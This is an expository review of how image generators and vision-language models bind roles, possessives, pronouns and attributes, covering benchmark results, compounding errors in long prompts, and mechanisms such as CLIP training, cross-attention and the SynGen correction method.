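Some vision-language models show something like the human shortcut of treating the first noun as the agent. Abtahi and Maksud asked models whether a sentence correctly described who was acting in a picture, using sentences that put either the agent or the patient first. On German sentences that began with the patient, MiniCPM-V-4.5 was right only 6.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was consistently reversing the roles. The agent and patient differed only in shirt colour and position, so plausibility couldn't have caused the error.

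Not every model had this problem. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect in all six languages, and InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90% on every set of patient-first sentences. But a model could understand the picture and the sentence separately and still do poorly at matching them. Qwen3-VL-8B identified the agent in 99% of the pictures and in all of the Turkish patient-first sentences, but matched those sentences to pictures with only 65.1% accuracy. Such a model could be a poor judge of role errors even if it passed separate tests of vision and grammar.

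### Relations in frontier models

A horse riding an astronaut remained difficult for image models for several years. In Marcus's *It's like déjà vu all over again*, DALL-E 3 failed on a version that added a bowl of cherries, and Google's Gemini succeeded only after several rewordings. In *Image generation*, Marcus reported that Imagen 4 failed on all four attempts in 2025.

By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 could draw a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle (example shared by Willison, 2026). This is a clear advance on the earlier failures, but it is a single picture, and the scene had been famous for four years. Besides the roles, the prompt described the layout, with the participants balanced on top of one another.

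Results on broader benchmarks are mixed. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists GenEval 2 verb scores of 86.7 for Nano Banana and 56.1 for its successor, Nano Banana 2, but the two figures come from different papers and may not be comparable. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests instructions that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating its defeat. Nano Banana Pro met every hard requirement in 27.8% of these tasks and GPT-Image-2.5 in 23.0%. Hu and colleagues kept only prompts that strong models found difficult, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary requests.

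Neither benchmark reports separate scores for the two directions of an action, so current models have no equivalent of the table for DALL-E 3 and its contemporaries. Researchers who need pictures of reversed roles still take precautions. The procedure in *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) starts with a short sentence with its subject and object swapped. A language model expands the sentence into a highly detailed description of what the viewer should see, and Gemini's image model then draws the scene.

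## Possessives, pronouns and other bindings carried by grammar

A possessive relates two things in a fixed direction, as "chasing" does, but usually without a verb to specify the relation. In "the girl's hat", the grammar makes the girl the possessor and the hat the thing possessed, but the reader has to infer the kind of relation from the nouns. A cat's tail is part of the cat, a girl's brother is her relative, and a girl's hat is something she owns or wears. Sometimes the nouns leave the relation open, as in "the girl's photograph", which may be one that she owns, took or appears in.

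Word order also determines what the whole phrase refers to. "The dog's owner" and "the owner's dog" describe the same relation, owns(x, y), where x is a person and y is a dog, but the first phrase refers to the person and the second to the dog. A picture of a woman walking her dog could illustrate either phrase. The difference becomes visible when the prompt adds a property. Given "the dog's owner is wearing a red scarf", a generator that confused the two phrases would put the scarf on the dog.

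Possessives can also form chains. "The girl's brother's hat" has two links, written in predicate notation as girl(x), brother(y, x), hat(u), has(y, u). The hat belongs to the brother, and the girl only identifies him, so a generator that ignored the links could easily put the hat on the girl. The order of the links also matters, since "the girl's brother's teacher" teaches the brother, while "the girl's teacher's brother" is a relative of the teacher.

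### What a picture can show

| Phrase | Link | What a picture can show |
|---|---|---|
| the cat's tail | Part | Whether the tail is on the cat |
| the girl's hat | Possession | Whether she is wearing or holding it, but not whether she owns it |
| the girl's brother | Kinship | A girl and a boy, but not that they are siblings |

Ownership has no fixed appearance, so researchers test for something visible instead, such as wearing, holding or being nearby. This makes scoring possible, but a picture of the girl's hat on a peg could be correct and still fail a test that requires her to wear it.

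Parts and clothing are easier to judge. *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of 1,600 prompts collected with graphic designers, covers both in its "part relation" category, which includes the prompt "a pilot with aviator sunglasses". Human raters scored each image from 1 to 5 on how well it matched its prompt. On part-relation prompts, DALL-E 3 averaged 4.2, Midjourney 6 averaged 3.8 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 2.9. All six image generators in the study scored lowest, or tied for lowest, on part relation among the five basic skills.

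The gaps were small, however, and the ratings apply to whole prompts, so a low rating could reflect a wrong colour or a missing object elsewhere in the picture. The pilot prompt also mentions only one person, so the generator can't give the sunglasses to the wrong person.

### A test of holding and wearing

Sueyoshi and Matsubara (2023), in *Predicated Diffusion*, tested possession more directly. They had noticed that generators sometimes drew an object as if it had been dropped on the ground when the prompt described a person holding it. They wrote ten prompts with verbs such as "having", "holding" and "wearing", including a lion wearing a crown and a panda having a suitcase. Each method produced 20 images per prompt, and human evaluators checked whether the subject was doing what the verb described.

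An image automatically counted as a failure if either object was missing or the two had merged, so the overall failure rate mixes omission with misbinding. Excluding the incomplete images gives a rough failure rate for images that contained both objects, shown in the last column of the table. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, this is (52.5 − 36.0) / (100 − 36.0) ≈ 26%.

| Method | Possession failures, all images | Object missing or merged | Possession failures, images with both objects |
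|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 52.5% | 36.0% | 26% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 51.5% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Predicated Diffusion | 29.5% | 7.0% | 24% |

Attend-and-Excite, which boosts neglected objects, halved the number of incomplete images but left the overall failure rate almost unchanged. The objects it added often ended up on the ground or in mid-air. Sueyoshi and Matsubara's own method, Predicated Diffusion, cut the overall rate by almost half. But among complete images it failed about as often as unmodified Stable Diffusion, so most of its gain seems to come from drawing both objects more often. This comparison is approximate because each method's complete images come from a different mix of prompts. Difficulty varied widely between prompts. Stable Diffusion failed in 16 of 20 images of a boy grasping a soccer ball but in only two of 20 images of a man holding a rabbit.

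Predicated Diffusion works by treating possession as overlap. For "a man holding a bag", it uses the rule

∀x. Bag(x) → Man(x),

where x is a position in the picture. The rule requires every position that belongs to the bag to belong to the man as well. The method estimates this from cross-attention. If A_Bag[i] and A_Man[i] measure, from 0 to 1, how strongly position i draws on the words "bag" and "man", the penalty is

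−Σ log(1 − A_Bag[i] × (1 − A_Man[i])).

A position where the attention for "bag" is 0.9 adds about 1.66 to the penalty if the attention for "man" is 0.1, but only about 0.09 if it is also 0.9. During the first half of the generation steps, the method adjusts the emerging image to reduce the total penalty.

The direction of the rule matters, as it does in the grammar. When Sueyoshi and Matsubara reversed it, the prompt about a panda having a suitcase produced something closer to a suitcase with a panda pattern. The rule can't represent possession at a distance, such as when a man's car is across the street from him.

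None of the ten prompts included a second possible owner, so the test can show whether the panda has the suitcase, but not whether the generator would give it to the panda rather than to a lion in the same scene. Sueyoshi and Matsubara tried one prompt with two candidates, "A white teddy bear with a green shirt and a smiling girl". The other methods often put the green shirt on the girl, although there are no counts of this error. "The teddy bear's green shirt" would have been a clearer test, because "with" can mean either that the bear is wearing the shirt or that the shirt is merely in the same scene.

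### Pronouns and early grammar tests

In linguistics, "binding" often refers to the rules that determine which noun a pronoun can stand for. In "Mary paints herself", the person in the painting is Mary, while in "Mary paints her" it is someone else. Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) included this contrast in a test of DALL-E 2 on eight grammatical phenomena. The other seven were passives, word order, coordination, comparatives, negation, ellipsis and structural ambiguity.

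DALL-E 2 produced such similar pictures for "the man paints a picture of himself" and "the man paints a picture of him" that a viewer could not reliably tell which prompt had produced which picture. This is a demanding test of drawing as well as grammar, because the face on the canvas has to match the painter's for "himself" and differ from it for "him".

Possessives were not among the eight phenomena, but several prompts tested who had what. One prompt described a man with water and a woman with orange juice, and every picture showed two people drinking orange juice. Another prompt was "The man is eating a sandwich and the woman an apple", where the reader has to supply the second verb. In half the pictures, the woman had the sandwich. DALL-E 2 also did better with "the man gave a letter to the woman" than with "the man gave the woman a letter", although the two mean the same thing. Some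 pictures showed the woman giving the letter to the man.

Leivada and colleagues argued that these failures reflected a qualitative difference between human language processing and current AI, not just details of implementation. One model and a small set of prompts are limited evidence for such a broad claim. They supported the contrast by citing the ages at which children master each construction, such as five and a half for "her" and "herself", but those ages came from separate studies with different tasks.

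Murphy, de Villiers and Lucero Morales made the comparison more direct in *A comparative investigation of compositional syntax and semantics in DALL·E* (2025) by prompting DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 with sentences from comprehension tests already used with several hundred children aged 2 to 7. Using the same sentences removes one source of difference, but the tasks remain unequal because the generators had to draw what the sentences described, while the children only had to understand them.

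Newer generators handle pronouns much better than older ones. One category of UniGenBench++, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests whether generators link each pronoun to the right thing. The table gives the percentage of these tests that generators passed on short English prompts.

| Model | Pronoun reference |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 54.6 |
| DALL-E 3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 84.9 |
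| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | 91.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o-1.5 | 97.8 |

Nano Banana Pro's pronoun score implies about 15 failures in 272 checks. The model scored lower on the benchmark's other two grammar categories, with 88.0 for keeping properties consistent across objects and 85.7 for negation.

These scores probably overstate how well the models resolve pronouns. One of the benchmark's sample prompts describes a young man in heavy rain whose clothes and hair stay dry. "His clothes" can only be the young man's, because the prompt mentions nobody else. If many of the pronoun prompts are like this, a generator could do well without choosing between possible referents. Stable Diffusion XL's results fit this explanation, since the model met more than half of the pronoun requirements but far fewer of the requirements for combining elements with their attributes. A harder test would use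 prompts such as "the girl hands the boy his hat" and "the girl hands the boy her hat", although the picture would still need some visible sign of whose hat it was.

### Choosing between "mine" and "yours"

Possessive pronouns add another difficulty because the right word depends on who is speaking. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared people with seven multimodal language models, which accept both text and images. The people and models chose words for a scene rather than drawing one.

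In each scene, a boy and a girl stood on opposite sides of a table with four objects. In the possessive task, the objects were two identical pairs, one at each end of the table, and each pair belonged to the nearer child. One child was looking at an object and preferred it. Participants played the speaker and chose one of four messages, each combining "I prefer" or "you prefer" with "mine" or "yours".

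Suppose the girl is looking at an object that belongs to the boy. The right message is "you prefer mine" if the boy is speaking and "I prefer yours" if the girl is. Both pronouns change with the speaker, although the object's owner stays the same. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Two other tasks used similar scenes. In the vocabulary task, participants chose the name of an object, and in the demonstrative task they chose between "this one" and "that one". A separate group of 120 English speakers did each task. The models received slightly different materials, in which a green square marked the preferred object and the text identified the speaker, the child who was looking, and who owned what.

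In the possessive task, people chose the right message 93% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the best model, Llama 4 Scout. For "this one" and "that one", people scored 83% and the best model, GPT-4o, 70.2%. Most of the models were close to human accuracy in the vocabulary task, so a failure to recognise the objects does not fully explain their difficulty with possessives.

When Dong and colleagues then removed the written statement of ownership, every model's accuracy in the possessive task fell substantially. Removing the visual cue identifying the target object made little difference as long as the text remained. The models therefore relied mainly on the written statement, whereas people had inferred ownership from where the objects were.

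When Dong and colleagues instructed the three strongest models, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o and Gemma 3, to reason step by step about who was speaking, who had the preference and who owned the object, all three came close to human accuracy. They improved mainly because they confused "mine" and "yours" less often. Giving them four solved examples instead improved only GPT-4o and made the other two worse. Similar step-by-step instructions hardly helped with "this one" and "that one".

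The success of the hints suggests that the models could use the ownership information but did not reliably combine it with the speaker's point of view unless prompted. All seven models are well behind current systems, so the gap may have changed in size. The result also concerns choosing a pronoun for a known situation, whereas an image generator has to work out the situation from the words.

### The least measured kind of binding

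Researchers have measured possessive binding much less than attribute or relation binding. None of the 27 requirement categories in UniGenBench++ is for possessives. Its "inclusion" category covers containment and hierarchy, which may overlap with part-whole relations but doesn't isolate them. Methods for correcting binding errors have a similar gap. *CoBind* (July 2026) converts a prompt into a graph that links attributes to objects and objects to one another. Its examples of links between objects are all spatial, such as "left of" and "inside", and it has no separate link for possession.

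Few tests would detect a possession or part assigned to the wrong owner, so there is no good estimate of how often current generators make this error. The shortage of reported errors is therefore not evidence that they handle possessives well. High colour scores are only weak evidence of this, since a model can give a hat the right colour and put it on the wrong child. The failures of Stable Diffusion 1.4 do not show that current models handle possessives badly.

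Benchmarks may also misclassify some possessive errors. If a prompt asks for "the girl's red hat and the boy's blue hat" and the picture shows the girl in blue and the boy in red, a checker would probably record two colour errors. The picture alone can't show whether the generator swapped the colours or the hats. A swap would be obvious with "the girl's hat and the boy's scarf". A direct test could pair that prompt with "the boy's hat and the girl's scarf", specify that both children are wearing their own things, and count pictures with a missing item separately from those with an item on the wrong child.

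## How errors add up in longer descriptions

Most tests described so far use prompts with one or two bindings. A longer description contains many more, and each can go wrong. To measure the effect, researchers split a prompt into *atoms*, single requirements that a checker can mark right or wrong. An atom can be an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. Atom-level accuracy is the share of atoms that come out right. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of pictures in which every atom is right.

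A misbound picture can score fairly well on atoms. If a generator reverses "a dog chasing a cat", both animals are present and only the relation is wrong, so the picture gets two atoms out of three. If it swaps the colours of a red cube and a blue sphere, the picture gets two out of four. Partial scores help track a model's progress, but neither picture shows what the user asked for. Users normally want one picture that matches the whole description, and only prompt-level accuracy measures that.

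### Human ratings on GenEval 2

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of accuracy. The benchmark has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 atoms. A template combines up to three kinds of object, each with an optional count and attribute, and can link them with relations such as "under" or "chasing". "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. For half of the prompts, human annotators marked which atoms were correct in pictures from eight models. For six of the models, the team also tested prompts that GPT-4o had expanded into detailed descriptions. The table gives the percentages that annotators marked as correct.

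| Model | Atoms, original prompts | Atoms, rewritten prompts | Whole prompts, original | Whole prompts, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 84.4 | 84.4 | 31.0 | 32.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 85.3 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 76.8 | 16.0 | 22.3 |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 80.4 | 15.3 | 29.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 64.5 | 69.3 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
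| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3 | – | 4.3 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | – | 2.5 | – |

Even the best system, Qwen-Image with prompt rewriting, produced fully correct pictures for little more than a third of the prompts. On the shorter prompts of the original GenEval, annotators accepted 96.7% of the pictures Nano Banana made from rewritten prompts. GenEval 2 also adds verbs and larger counts, so length is not the only difference. But a near-perfect score on short prompts is a poor predictor of performance on longer ones.

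Qwen-Image got 99% of the requested objects and 86% of the attributes right, but only 70% of counts, 71% of verbs and 60% of positions. Kamath and colleagues say many of the attribute errors were properties that ended up on the wrong object, but they don't say how many. A wrong count is not a binding error, so the prompt-level failures include much besides binding errors.

### Why small error rates compound

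Suppose each atom has the same probability p of being right, and atoms fail independently. A prompt with n atoms is then fully correct with probability pⁿ. GenEval 2 has equally many prompts of each length, so the expected prompt-level accuracy is

(p³ + p⁴ + … + p¹⁰) / 8.

For Qwen-Image with rewriting, p = 0.853 and the formula gives 38%, close to the observed 35.8%. An error rate of about 15% per atom is therefore enough to explain why nearly two-thirds of the pictures failed.

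The match is close on average but not at particular lengths. The published results by length agree with the averages for the original prompts, on which Qwen-Image's atom-level accuracy was 82%.

| Atoms in the prompt | Predicted accuracy (0.82ⁿ) | Observed accuracy, Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 58% |
| 4 | 45% | 46% |
| 5 | 37% | 40% |
| 6 | 30% | 34% |
| 7 | 25% | 10% |
| 8 | 20% | 20% |
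| 9 | 17% | 4% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% |

With up to six atoms, Qwen-Image did slightly better than the formula predicts. For the 100 pictures with nine or ten atoms, the formula predicts about 15 successes, but only three succeeded. Nano Banana's success rate dropped similarly, to 12% at nine atoms and 4% at ten, where the same calculation predicts 22% and 18%.

Errors clustering in the same pictures can't explain this, because clustering would leave more of the other pictures free of errors and raise prompt-level accuracy above the prediction.

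Part of the explanation is that longer prompts contain a larger share of difficult atoms. With at most three kinds of object, a ten-atom prompt has to include at least four counts and relations, whereas a three-atom prompt can include only one. Consider a prompt with three objects, three attributes, two counts and two positions. At Qwen-Image's rates for each type, the chance of getting everything right is

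0.991³ × 0.856³ × 0.703² × 0.602² ≈ 11%.

That is still far above 2%. The remaining gap suggests that each requirement becomes harder to meet as the scene fills up, perhaps because more objects compete for space and attributes. Atom-level accuracy at each length would test this directly, but Kamath and colleagues report it only for the whole benchmark.

Even if the formula held at every length, long prompts would require very reliable models. A generator would need about 99% accuracy on each atom to get 90% of ten-atom prompts fully right.

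### Results for newer models

The models tested in GenEval 2 are now well behind the best ones. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated from 1 to 10 how well pictures matched their prompts. Qwen-Image averaged 3.04, compared with 8.76 for Nano Banana 2 and 8.96 for GPT-Image-2.

*Look Back to Move Forward* lists a GenEval 2 score of 63.4 for Nano Banana 2, up from 44.6 for Nano Banana. A judge model estimates the probability that each atom is right, and a picture's score is the geometric mean of those probabilities. The score is therefore not the percentage of pictures that are fully correct. If nine atoms are certain and a tenth has a probability of 0.01, the picture scores 0.01^(1/10) ≈ 0.63 although it almost certainly fails the prompt. Human annotators found that only 31% of Nano Banana's pictures were fully correct, so Nano Banana 2's prompt-level accuracy is probably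 also well below its score.

The two models' verb scores can't be compared directly, because Nano Banana's came from human annotators and Nano Banana 2's from a judge model. Kamath and colleagues' judge gave four leading models an average verb score of 31.4, while human annotators gave them 65.0.

Wang and colleagues also raised the score of Qwen-Image-2512, an updated version of Qwen-Image, from 29.0 to 84.3 by letting an AI agent check each picture and then edit it or generate another. The agent averaged 2.6 generations or edits per prompt. It worked from a ready-made list of atoms, which ordinary users don't supply, and submitted the picture with the highest geometric mean, so some of the gain may come from optimising for the benchmark's own kind of score.

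People have evaluated recent models on a narrower kind of scene. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested them on arrangements of three to nine cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each prompt gave the number of objects and one, three or six constraints, such as "every cube has a sphere behind it". Two of the researchers recorded the objects in each picture, and a logic program checked whether the recorded scene met the constraints.

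Nano Banana Pro satisfied 85% of prompts with one constraint, 48% with three and 20% with six. If each constraint failed independently, it would have satisfied 61% with three and 37% with six. GPT-Image-2 fell from 58% to 20% and then to zero, close to the 19% and 4% expected if failures were independent. These expected rates are probably too low, because they count the risk of drawing the wrong number of objects once per constraint, although each prompt states the number only once. Both models therefore probably decline more steeply than they would if failures were independent.

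The absolute figures need more caution. Abraham and colleagues tested only 25 satisfiable sets of three constraints and 25 of six, and they used cheaper settings, including a low-quality tier for GPT-Image-2. Much of that model's difficulty was with counting. When they ignored the total number of objects, the model's success with one constraint rose from 58% to 83%. Constraints with "every" or "only" test logic as well as binding. On constraints about single objects, Nano Banana Pro scored between 91% and 98%.

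Longer descriptions can also contradict themselves. Abraham and colleagues combined constraints automatically, and their benchmark contains 69 impossible sets of six constraints alongside the 25 possible ones. A person describing a real scene would presumably produce fewer conflicts. The researchers told the models to return an empty scene if the description was contradictory, but Nano Banana Pro did so for only about 23% of the impossible prompts and GPT-Image-2 for 1% at most. For the rest, the models drew scenes that necessarily violated at least one constraint.

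### Crowded scenes

*Easier Painting than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested much denser prompts. Its benchmark, T2I-CoReBench, includes scenes with about 25 objects, subjects with about 20 attributes and scenes with about 15 relations. A judge model answers a yes-or-no question about each element, and the score is the share of elements judged correct.

ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 had the highest composition score of the 28 models. It scored 91.5% on prompts with many objects, 84.5% on those with many attributes and 75.0% on those with many relations. These scores are closer to atom-level than to prompt-level accuracy. If each of 15 relations had an independent 75% chance of being right, all of them would be right in about 1% of pictures. The true share could be higher if errors are concentrated in the hardest prompts.

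The attribute score is a limited measure of binding because its prompts attach many attributes to a single subject. They test whether a generator can follow a long list, but not whether it can divide the list correctly between two subjects. Li and colleagues extended the comparison to 38 models in the version presented at a 2026 conference, and still found that composition was limited in dense scenes.

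Some models, however, follow detailed descriptions fairly well. On the 48 hard prompts used by Abdoli and colleagues, Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2 each missed an average of 0.5 criteria per prompt, so each met every listed criterion on roughly half of the prompts or more. The pictures also had other errors, about 0.8 per prompt for Nano Banana Pro and 1.0 for FLUX.2, so fewer may have been entirely correct.

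### Prompts selected for difficulty

Scores are much lower on GenOlympiad, the October 2026 benchmark by Hu and colleagues. Nano Banana Pro, the best dedicated image model on its 801 tasks, scored 23.9 out of 100 under strict scoring, where a picture must meet every hard requirement in the task, and 40.0 under relaxed scoring, which gives partial credit. A picture that fails a basic check, such as whether the main objects are visible, gets zero on both.

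These figures come from tasks chosen to be difficult, so they don't measure how often models misbind in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues ran candidate tasks on five image models and kept a task only if fewer than three of them got full marks and the average score was low. This filtering may also have lowered the scores of those five models, which included GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 but not Nano Banana Pro.

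Many of the tasks also test abilities other than binding. One requires 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, and others require correct chemical diagrams, realistic physics or current facts about the world.

Hu and colleagues excluded some prompts that resemble binding tests. One was for a still life with eight relations, including a red cup to the left of a blue book and a pink eraser inside a white bowl. They recorded that GPT-Image-2 drew it correctly and Seedream failed, and they classed complex relations among many objects as a strength of GPT-Image-2.

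This is a single trial, and the verdict can't be literally right, because no picture could fully satisfy the published prompt, which specifies "exactly eight objects" but lists ten. The published text is a translation, which may have introduced the mismatch. Even so, the example shows that a current model can handle eight relations. This is compatible with GPT-Image-2's zero score on six constraints in LogicVal, because LogicVal used a low-quality setting and harder logical conditions.

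Hu and colleagues also tested whether rewriting the prompt helped GPT-Image-2.5. Rewriting prompts with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol raised the image model's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0 and its relaxed score from 29.6 to 48.9. A specialised rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference. A second run with the original prompts gave a strict score of 14.2, so the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

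The improvement was greatest where the rewriter could work out the answer in words. On tasks that required a calculation, the strict score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. On spatial and three-dimensional tasks, it fell from 18.4 to 12.5, while the relaxed score hardly changed. A language model can replace a calculation with its result, but the image model still has to place each object correctly.

Language models did better on the spatial tasks when they drew the pictures by writing code. GPT-6 Astra had a strict score of 26.7 on these tasks, compared with 11.2 for Nano Banana Pro. Its strict score on the whole benchmark was 40.5. GPT-6 Astra could also search the web, and its pictures scored lower for visual quality.

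## Where image generators lose the binding

The link between "red" and "cube" can fail at several points between the prompt and the picture. The text encoder may produce vectors that don't record which colour goes with which shape. Cross-attention may apply "red" to the wrong part of the image. The image network may also have learned too little about arrangements that were rare in its training pictures. Researchers have found evidence for each fault and disagree about which matters most.

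### What contrastive training rewards

Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Each condenses its input into a single summary vector. Training rewards the model when an image's vector has a higher cosine similarity to the vector of its own caption than to the vectors of other captions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

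Each training step uses a batch of N pictures and their N captions. If s_ij is the similarity between picture i and caption j, the loss for picture i is

L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ],

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption among all N. A second term does the same for each caption across the N pictures. The method is called contrastive training because the model learns by telling right pairs from wrong ones.

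What the model learns therefore depends on the wrong captions in each batch. CLIP's original batches held 32,768 image-caption pairs. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the other captions might mention a beach, a wedding and a used car, and the model can reject them all because none mentions a cube. Binding matters only if the batch also contains "a blue cube and a red sphere". A model that ignores binding gives both captions the same similarity to the picture, so its probability for the right one can't exceed one half, and its loss on that picture is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. If such a caption turned up for one picture in 10,000 (an invented figure), ignoring binding would add only about 0.00007 to the average loss.

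*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* supports this explanation with a retrieval test. When the researchers shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections, most models were only slightly worse at matching captions with pictures. When CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one with its adjectives swapped, such as "the open cat and the crouched door", it was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. Adding captions with altered word order to the training batches as wrong answers improved results significantly, as one would expect if their absence had caused the weakness.

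### What the vectors keep

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem lies deeper, in the geometry of the vectors. They require a picture of two objects to be more similar to the names of those objects than to any other name. They also require different pairings of the same objects and attributes to have different vectors. Their proof that no set of vectors can do both has three steps:

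1. The best vector for a picture of a cube and a sphere points in the direction v(cube) + v(sphere).
2. An attribute shifts an object's vector slightly towards the attribute's own vector, so that v(red cube) = (1 − δ) v(cube) + p t(red), where δ is small.
3. The vector for a red cube and a blue sphere is then proportional to (1 − δ)[v(cube) + v(sphere)] + p t(red) + q t(blue).

A blue cube and a red sphere produce the same sum as a red cube and a blue sphere, if neither colour is more typical of one shape than of the other.

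The proof's weak point is its first step, which assumes the highest-scoring vector. The requirement is only that the right names score higher than the wrong ones, so a vector slightly to one side of the sum, in a direction that records the pairing, would also meet it. The proof therefore applies to vectors that are ideal for naming a picture's contents, and doesn't establish that a single vector can never hold a binding.

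Measurements show that CLIP's vectors hold bindings, even though CLIP matches pictures with captions badly. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on pictures of two coloured shapes. It chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 56% of the time. They then trained linear decoders to read the colour of a particular object, such as the cube, from a single text or image vector. On colour-shape combinations that the decoders had not seen, accuracy was 100% for text vectors and 96% for image vectors, compared with 12% for guessing. A linear adjustment to the text vectors, trained with swapped captions, improved CLIP's matching.

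A control experiment makes the decoder results less impressive. Koishigarina and colleagues trained other encoders only to list the attributes present, not to link them to objects. Decoders still reached 85% on those text vectors, although knowing the two colours but not which object has which should give only about 50%. Some trace of the pairing evidently survives in a text vector even when the encoder isn't trained to keep it, but it is of little use to a system that hasn't been trained to use it.

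Most image generators also receive the separate word vectors. According to *TextTIGER* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX add T5, a language model trained only on text, and Qwen-Image uses a Qwen language model instead. Findings about CLIP's summary vector therefore apply only indirectly to these generators.

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested whether information flows between the vectors of individual words in a prompt. They encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors of one word or phrase, replaced all the others with the vectors of blank padding, and generated a picture from the result. If the picture showed something from elsewhere in the prompt, the kept vectors contained information from other words. The main tests used FLUX, whose principal encoder is T5, and covered 15,950 pairs of items from 1,053 prompts.

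In 89% of the pairs, the test found no sign that information had passed between the words. For "a green dog", the vector for "dog" on its own produced a dog with no sign of green. This suggests that T5 often leaves the colour and the object in separate vectors, so the image network has to combine them. However, the test shows only what the network draws from one vector in isolation. The vector for "dog" could contain a link to "green" that has no visible effect until both vectors are present.

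In the other 11% of pairs, information did flow, sometimes with bad results. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produced a pool table, while in "a pool by a chair" it produced a swimming pool. A request for a standing zebra near a bus station produced a zebra crossing. These are errors of word meaning rather than binding, but they show that one item in a prompt can distort how the encoder represents another. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts with such errors and replaced each distorted vector with one encoded without the misleading context. The error rate fell from 94% to 14% in one version of FLUX and from 79% to 20% in another, so the encoder caused most of these errors.

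### Cross-attention and SynGen

Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, give the usual formula for cross-attention:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV.

Q contains one query vector for each region of the image, K and V contain a key and a value vector for each word, and d is the length of a query or key. The softmax turns a region's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the region receives the weighted average of the words' values. If part of the sphere gives "red" and "blue" equal weight, it receives as much information about red as about blue. Leakage can arise in the same way. In *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), attention for the T5 vectors of "blue sky" sometimes spread to the ocean.

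SynGen, Rassin and colleagues' correction method, works on these weights. It first runs the prompt through a standard grammar parser, finds the nouns that stand for objects, and collects each noun's modifiers. For the cube and the sphere, this gives the pairs (red, cube) and (blue, sphere).

The method then compares the words' attention maps. A word's map records how strongly each position in the image draws on that word, scaled so that the values add up to 1. The distance between two maps A and B is

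dist(A, B) = ½ Σ A log(A/B) + ½ Σ B log(B/A),

summed over all positions. It is zero for identical maps and grows as they separate. The loss has two parts. The first adds up the distances between each noun n and its modifiers m:

L_pos = Σ dist(m, n).

The second rewards distance from the unrelated words u, where U is the set of words outside the noun's own group:

L_neg = −Σ (1/|U|) Σ_u ½ [dist(m, u) + dist(u, n)].

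The total loss is L = L_pos + L_neg. Suppose an image has only a left and a right half, and each word has 90% of its attention on one side. The distance between two attention maps is then 0 if they are on the same side and 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 if they are on opposite sides. If we ignore "a" and "and", the loss is about −3.5 when each colour is on the same side as its own shape, and about +1.8 when the colours are swapped.

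During the first 25 of 50 generation steps, SynGen calculates the loss and adjusts the unfinished image z to reduce it:

z′ = z − α∇L,

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The image network then continues from z′. Its weights stay the same, so the method needs no further training. Correcting fewer steps left too many misbindings, and correcting more made the images blurry.

For each prompt, three raters compared pictures from four methods and chose the picture that best matched the description. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which a majority chose each method, and the percentage of attributes that appeared on the wrong object, measured in a separate evaluation.

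| Prompts | Chose SynGen | Chose Attend-and-Excite | Chose Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Misplaced attributes, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Misplaced attributes, SynGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pairs | 38.4 | 18.1 | 1.7 | 68.6 | 23.8 |
| Many or unusual modifiers | 24.8 | 13.3 | 3.8 | 30.4 | 19.5 |
| Natural captions, half with swapped colours | 28.0 | 11.2 | 4.8 | 27.2 | 14.4 |

SynGen won every comparison, but on the two harder sets, about half of the prompts had no majority winner. On the natural captions, it put 64% of the attributes on the right object, compared with 53% for Stable Diffusion. Both methods left out about a third of the objects.

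These results show that changing attention changes binding, so cross-attention is a point of failure. They don't show that the text encoder had preserved the binding, because SynGen gets the binding from the parser. Trusca and colleagues similarly use a parser. Their method generates the image once to find the region each noun attends to, then generates it again while blocking each modifier's attention outside its noun's region.

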